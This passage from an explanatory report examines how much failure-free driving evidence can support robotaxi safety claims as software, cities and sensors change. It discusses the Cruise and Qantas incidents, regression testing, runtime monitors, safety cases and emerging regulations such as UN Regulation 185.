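Other operators have met surprises too. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times. The best-documented case involved Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned. On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but struck her. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled over to the edge of the road, as it was designed to do after a minor one, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

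California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. In its recall report that November, which covered 950 cars, Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver, which gives a 39% chance of at least one such crash at the higher rate and 5% at the lower. Cruise was somewhat unlucky to encounter this hazard so early. But if there are many hazards this rare, a fleet that drives this far will probably encounter at least one, and nobody can predict which.

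Aviation has an even rarer example, in hand-written software. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 cruising off Western Australia twice pitched nose down without a command from the pilots. At least 119 people were injured. In its final report in 2011, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the dives to a faulty sensor unit combined with a gap in the flight control software.

The software used three measurements of the angle at which air meets the wing, and normally averaged the first two. If either of those jumped away from the others, the software used the last good value for 1.2 seconds, then returned to the current readings. This protected the aircraft from a single false spike and from nearly every pattern of repeated spikes. But if a second spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, the software treated it as a valid reading. On this flight, the sensor unit produced repeated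 spikes, and two of them had this timing. The flight computers reacted as if the aircraft were close to stalling and pushed the nose down.

The bureau knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340. It never found out what had made the sensor unit fail. Airbus could still correct the software because the gap was in a short written procedure, and engineers could work out exactly which timings let a spike through. Waymo's engineers had no comparable list of every closure their cars might fail to recognise.

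## How long test evidence stays valid as software and surroundings change

When Waymo fixed the school-bus fault, it replaced the software that had driven its most recent miles. Every fix creates a new release, and strictly speaking, the old release's failure-free miles do not count as evidence for the new one. Roads and sensors also change over a service life of many years.

### Which assumption each change breaks

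A statistical claim about future failures assumes that a trip is as likely to fail later as it was during the test. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, point out that this is certain only if neither the vehicle nor its use changes. Three common changes break the assumption in different ways:

| Change | What is no longer true | Example at the crossing |
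|---|---|---|
| New release | The software in use is the software that was tested | Retraining changes how the detector scores black clothing |
| New city or season | The tests follow the operational profile | Wet roads become more common |
| Ageing sensors | The hardware in use is like the hardware that was tested | A worn lens lets less light reach the camera |

When engineers change a line of hand-written software, they can often trace which functions depend on it and retest those. But retraining a neural network adjusts weights throughout the network, so adding pictures of flooded roads to the training data might change how it scores a pedestrian.

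Moving to a new city can invalidate a safety claim even if the software stays the same. Suppose a fleet drives 50 million miles without a death in a city where 1% of miles are in rain. By the rule of three, its death rate there is below 6 per 100 million miles. The fleet then moves to a city where 15% of miles are in rain. It has driven only 500,000 miles in rain, so the same rule shows only that its death rate in rain is below 600 per 100 million miles. As far as this evidence shows, driving in rain could account for up to 90 deaths per 100 million miles in the new city.

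*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) shows how to adjust a conventional program's reliability bound using the change in how often each segment of code runs. This method doesn't help with a neural network, because the network runs the same code for nearly every image. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Waymo reassesses its risks when it enters a new city or adds a new vehicle platform.

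The profile can also drift while the fleet stays in one place. Pedestrians who learn that robotaxis always yield may step into the road more boldly. Bishop and colleagues suggest that traffic could become more benign as more of it is automated.

Sensors age gradually, and at a different rate on each car. In the earlier example of fading light, the detector barely recognised the pedestrian at 5 lux and missed her at 4. A lens that has aged to let through a fifth less light could make the car fail at 5 lux, a condition it passed when new.

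### What one release can show before the next replaces it

Suppose a fleet drives 50 million miles a quarter, close to Waymo's pace in early 2026, and each release stays in service for 11 weeks. That is how long it took from the date of Waymo's release with the school-bus fault to the start of the repair. A quarter has 13 weeks, so one release drives

50 million × 11/13 ≈ 42 million miles

If nobody dies in those miles, the upper limit on the death rate is about 7 per 100 million miles, or 6.5 times the human rate. Lowering that limit to the human rate takes 275 million miles without a death. Bishop and colleagues cite a Bayesian calculation that reduces the distance to 69 million miles, which still takes 18 weeks to drive, and it applies only if the assessor is already 90% sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target.

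One release can support claims about more frequent events. The same kind of claim about reported injuries needs 3.9 million miles, which take the company about a week to gather. For deaths, the company would have to leave known faults unfixed while it gathered the miles, or find a way to use miles from earlier releases.

### Arguing that the new release is no worse

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini's *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (2022) shows how much an old release's record can contribute to confidence in a new one. Let φ be the assessor's confidence that the new release fails no more often than the old one, however safe the old one is. This confidence must come from analysing the change. If the old release has a practically unlimited failure-free record, confidence in the new one follows the earlier formula for conservative Bayesian inference,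 with φ in place of the prior confidence θ. Before the new release has driven at all, confidence in it equals φ, and more experience with the old release cannot raise it.

Suppose the claim is again that the death rate is at most the human one, with a tenth of that rate as the stricter limit in the formula. An assessor who is 50% sure of the new release and ignores the old record reaches 60% confidence after 42 million miles without a death. An assessor who has an ample old record and is 90% sure that the change did no harm starts at 90% and reaches 93% after the same distance. The old record helps most when the new release has driven little. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) reports the same result for systems that may contain no faults.

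Suppose the assessor knows only that systems built by the new method are at least as safe as systems built by the old method in 90% of comparisons, not that this 90% figure holds however safe the old system really is. A long failure-free record then shows that this particular old system is exceptionally safe, which makes it harder for the new one to match. In the worst case consistent with the assessor's beliefs, more good experience with the old system eventually lowers confidence in the new one. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues discuss an example in which this decline starts after about 500 million failure-free uses.

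The stronger assumption is reasonable if engineers add an independent monitor that can only make the system safer. The new system then fails only where the old one would also have failed, unless the engineers made a mistake in the design or analysis. This argument doesn't apply to retraining, which may fix one case and break another.

A company could instead point to its history of harmless updates. By the rule of three, it would need about 60 consecutive harmless updates to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of updates do harm. At 11 weeks per update, that would take nearly 13 years. The company would also have to know that each update was harmless, and deaths are too rare to show this. If the software started with the same death rate as human drivers and an update doubled it, the update would cause on average about half an extra death in 42 million miles.

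Doubts about individual updates also add up. With 95% confidence that each of five independent updates was harmless, the chance that all five were harmless is about 77%. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues leave combining evidence across many changes to future work. Pooling the miles of all releases, as Waymo does, assumes that evidence from earlier releases remains valid after later updates.

### Claiming less, for a shorter time

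Bishop and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by asking only whether the fleet will get through a limited period without a software-caused accident. If an assessor is 92% sure that the system has no dangerous faults, then after any failure-free period the assessor can be 95% confident that the fleet will complete five times as much further operation without such an accident.

For a fleet of constant size, a clean year supports the next five years. If the fleet grows by the same number of vehicles every month, its total mileage grows with the square of time, so the clean year supports only √6 − 1, or about 1.45, further years. The company can therefore control its risk by limiting how fast the fleet grows.

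This method suits a self-driving truck in a mine, where the surroundings are controlled and the software rarely changes. Bishop and colleagues don't expect anyone to have much confidence that a car for public roads is free of faults. For such cars, they limit the method to early operation and to the time between upgrades, unless someone can show that an upgrade did no harm.

### Retesting after an update

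Regression testing means rerunning old tests after a change to see whether anything that worked has stopped working. Results from one release do not carry over to the next, even though the tests are reused.

Running all the tests takes time, especially when a manufacturer sends updates over the air to several models of car. Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, propose choosing tests by their robustness values in the old release. Their tool, CRISP, starts with the tests that the old software came closest to failing. If all the vehicles have similar robustness values in a scenario, CRISP can test only the one with the lowest value and apply that verdict to the rest.

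They simulated seven vehicles, from a city car to a pickup truck, in 22 driving scenarios. One component kept the distance to the car ahead and the other kept the vehicle in its lane. After leaving out scenarios that barely exercised lane keeping, they had 224 tests, all of which the original software passed. They then made five updates, one at a time. The next table shows what happened when CRISP ran just one vehicle per scenario:

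| Update | Tests that failed | Failures missed | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking limited to 10% of full force | 46 of 133 | 7 | 26% |
| Shorter following distance and weaker braking | 23 of 133 | 1 | 26% |
| Steering limited to 10% | 33 of 91 | 6 | 30% |
| Controller plans 7 steps ahead instead of 30 | 25 of 91 | 17 | 30% |
| Road curvature signal reduced to a tenth | 7 of 91 | 0 | 30% |

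On average, this found 79% of the failures. That figure is generous because a skipped test counts as a detected failure if the vehicle that represented it failed. The reported times are also hard to reconcile. Bombarda and colleagues give 59 hours for all 224 tests but about 15 and 9.5 hours for the two components. Running one vehicle in seven should also save much more than 30%.

Reordering the tests without removing any loses no failures. CRISP scored 0.74 on a scale where higher values mean that failures appear earlier, compared with 0.49 for random order. An older method that looks for abrupt jumps in the output scored 0.69, but it needed fewer tests on average to find the first failure (1.6, compared with 3.0 for CRISP). For the shorter following distance, random order also found the first failure sooner than CRISP did.

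Bombarda and colleagues name two conditions for CRISP to work. The tests closest to failure before the update must still be the most dangerous ones afterwards, and the vehicle must behave similarly before and after the update. The second condition did not hold when the updated controller planned fewer steps ahead, and CRISP missed 17 of 25 failures.

Their controllers calculate each command from a model of the car's motion and are not learned. The updates were also drastic, whereas a manufacturer mostly needs to find subtle faults. With learned perception, the first condition is doubtful even for small updates, because the robustness value can stay flat until the detector misses the pedestrian, as in the fading-light example.

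Reusing the same tests also weakens statistical evidence. A release that fails in 3 of every 1,000 encounters has a 5% chance of passing 1,000 random ones. If engineers try 20 equally bad candidates, each failing independently, and ship any that passes, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Testers can keep the old encounters for finding faults, but they need newly drawn ones to support a claimed failure rate.

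### Detecting unfamiliar input

A car can also check for unfamiliar inputs while it drives. A detector compares each new image with the training data and raises an alarm if the image is too different. The surprise score described earlier is one way to measure the difference.

Engineers usually set the alarm level using ordinary driving. If they score 9,999 ordinary encounters and place the alarm level at the 100th highest score, the next ordinary encounter has at most a 1% chance of setting off the alarm, by the same ranking argument as in conformal prediction. This guarantee covers only false alarms. To guarantee a limit on missed dangers, engineers would need a representative sample of unfamiliar situations, which they don't have.

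Even a detector that never missed a danger would be hard to use at this setting. If one in 10 million encounters is both unfamiliar and dangerous, the detector would raise about 100,000 false alarms for each real one. A car that braked at every alarm would itself be a hazard, but raising the alarm threshold would make the detector miss more real dangers.

The alarms are more useful across the whole fleet. A fleet with 10,000 encounters a day should produce at most about 100 alarms a day, give or take 20. If the number rises to 200 and stays there, the engineers know that conditions have changed, perhaps because winter has come or the lenses are wearing out. But a new danger that occurs in one encounter in 10,000 would add at most about one alarm a day, too few to notice amid the usual variation.

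Familiar situations can also be dangerous. A school bus is a familiar sight, and the Waymo that drove into a flooded road had detected the water. Zheng and colleagues want perception components to report "unknown" when their results are unreliable, but this does not help if the car recognises the hazard and then takes the wrong action.

### Switching to a simpler controller

A monitor can check the car's actions instead of its inputs. In the Simplex architecture, which Zheng and colleagues include in their agenda, a learned controller drives most of the time. When a monitor detects a breach of the safety limits, it switches to a simpler controller that engineers have verified.

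At the crossing, the simple controller could just brake. By the earlier figures, a car at 40 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s² stops within 11 metres, including a delay of 0.2 seconds. If the monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, the car may travel another 1.1 metres between checks. The monitor therefore has to switch to the simple controller when a pedestrian standing in the car's path is 12.1 metres away.

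The proof that the car stops in time does not depend on the learned controller, so it is one of the few kinds of evidence that remain fully valid when engineers retrain it. However, the proof assumes particular brakes and road conditions. On a wet road that limits braking to 5 m/s², the car needs 15.6 metres to stop, so a switch at 12.1 metres comes too late.

The monitor also needs the pedestrian's position. If it gets this from the same learned perception as the main controller, any failure to detect her affects both. A separate sensor such as lidar helps unless fog prevents both sensors from detecting her.

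Sometimes no simple action is safe. Stopping is dangerous on a freeway or a railway crossing. The Cruise car that dragged a woman in San Francisco was performing a manoeuvre meant to make the car safe after a collision.

Bishop and colleagues add that nobody can estimate a monitor's effectiveness separately from the vehicle it protects. Suppose the old release gets into 100 dangerous situations per million encounters, and the monitor prevents a crash in 99 of them. Retraining eliminates 90 of these situations, all of which the monitor already handled. The monitor then prevents a crash in nine of the remaining ten, so the car still crashes once per million encounters. An engineer who assumed that the monitor would still miss only 1% of dangerous situations would have predicted one crash per 10 million encounters.

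### Restricting where the cars drive

Narrowing the operating domain, as Waymo did by taking its cars off freeways, preserves more test evidence than most changes. If the driving record supports an upper limit of 6 deaths per 100 million miles, and a fifth of the miles were on freeways, the rate on other roads is at most 6/0.8, or 7.5 per 100 million miles.

This holds if the software stays the same and the car uses the other roads in the same proportions as before. But some freeway trips move to city streets, where the cars meet more pedestrians. The restriction also works only if the car or the company can recognise the excluded condition in time, which is easier for freeways than for floods.

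### Checking the safety case against service data

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use. Once the system is in service, engineers can test the safety case's claims with safety performance indicators, which compare measured rates with the rates assumed in the argument.

In *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) favour updating the argument as such data arrive. Koopman explains on his blog that one incident need not invalidate the argument. If the safety case allows one incident of some kind per 100 million miles, a release that drives 42 million miles has a 34% chance of at least one, a 7% chance of two or more, and about a 1% chance of three or more. One incident is compatible with the claim, but three would be strong evidence against it.

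Indicators based on more frequent events reveal changes sooner. If the cars come too close to a pedestrian once every 10,000 miles, the fleet records about 385 cases a week, enough to detect a 20% rise within that week. Bishop and colleagues warn that the link between such indicators and accidents is uncertain. An update could make the cars keep a greater distance in ordinary traffic but also introduce a rare fatal failure. The cars' logs may also omit pedestrians that the cars failed to detect.

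*CUBICS* (2026) discusses subjective logic as a way to use such data in a safety case without a probability model of the whole system. Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. By its usual formula, 98 passes and no failures give 98% belief and 2% uncertainty. After an update, engineers could move some of the belief to uncertainty, but they would still have to justify how much.

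### What the rules require during service

Several standards and regulations now treat safety as something to maintain over the whole service life:

| Document | Status | Duties after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Standard, published in 2022 | Monitor vehicles in the field for hazards that arise without any broken part, and respond to them |
| UL 4600 | US standard; third edition in 2023 | Keep the safety case up to date, using safety performance indicators |
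| ISO/PAS 8800 | Provisional specification for AI in road vehicles, published in 2024 | Check in operation that the assumptions made about learned components still hold |
| UN Regulation 185 | Approved in June 2026; not in force in early December | Monitor and report performance under an audited safety management system |
| EASA's machine-learning guidance | Non-binding concept paper, 2024; consultation on formal specifications opened in November 2025 | Record operating data for continuing safety assessment, and monitor whether inputs stay within the operating domain |

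ISO 21448 lets manufacturers set their own validation targets, so compliance alone does not establish a particular failure rate. EASA's 2024 paper does not cover systems that keep learning in flight. Test evidence is easier to keep valid for the systems it does cover, because their networks change only when the developer issues a new version.

The UN regulation covers cars, buses, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. The Secretary-General received the text on 28 July, and countries have six months from the UN's notice to object (United Nations, 2026). The secretary of the responsible working party expects the regulation to enter into force in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*.

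Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the draft requires an automated driving system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Japan's representative told the UN vehicle forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This approach is sensible when no practical test could establish each release's death rate. But the regulation then protects the public only if manufacturers detect problems quickly and report them honestly, and authorities act on the reports.

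An older UN rule, Regulation 156, already requires manufacturers to assess, before each software update, whether it affects an approved system. In May 2026, shortly before the vote, experts were still discussing how this should work for automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs records that their working lists included "system updates and thresholds" and the practical implementation of in-service monitoring. Their guidance on interpreting the regulation was still a draft, with a revised version due in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).
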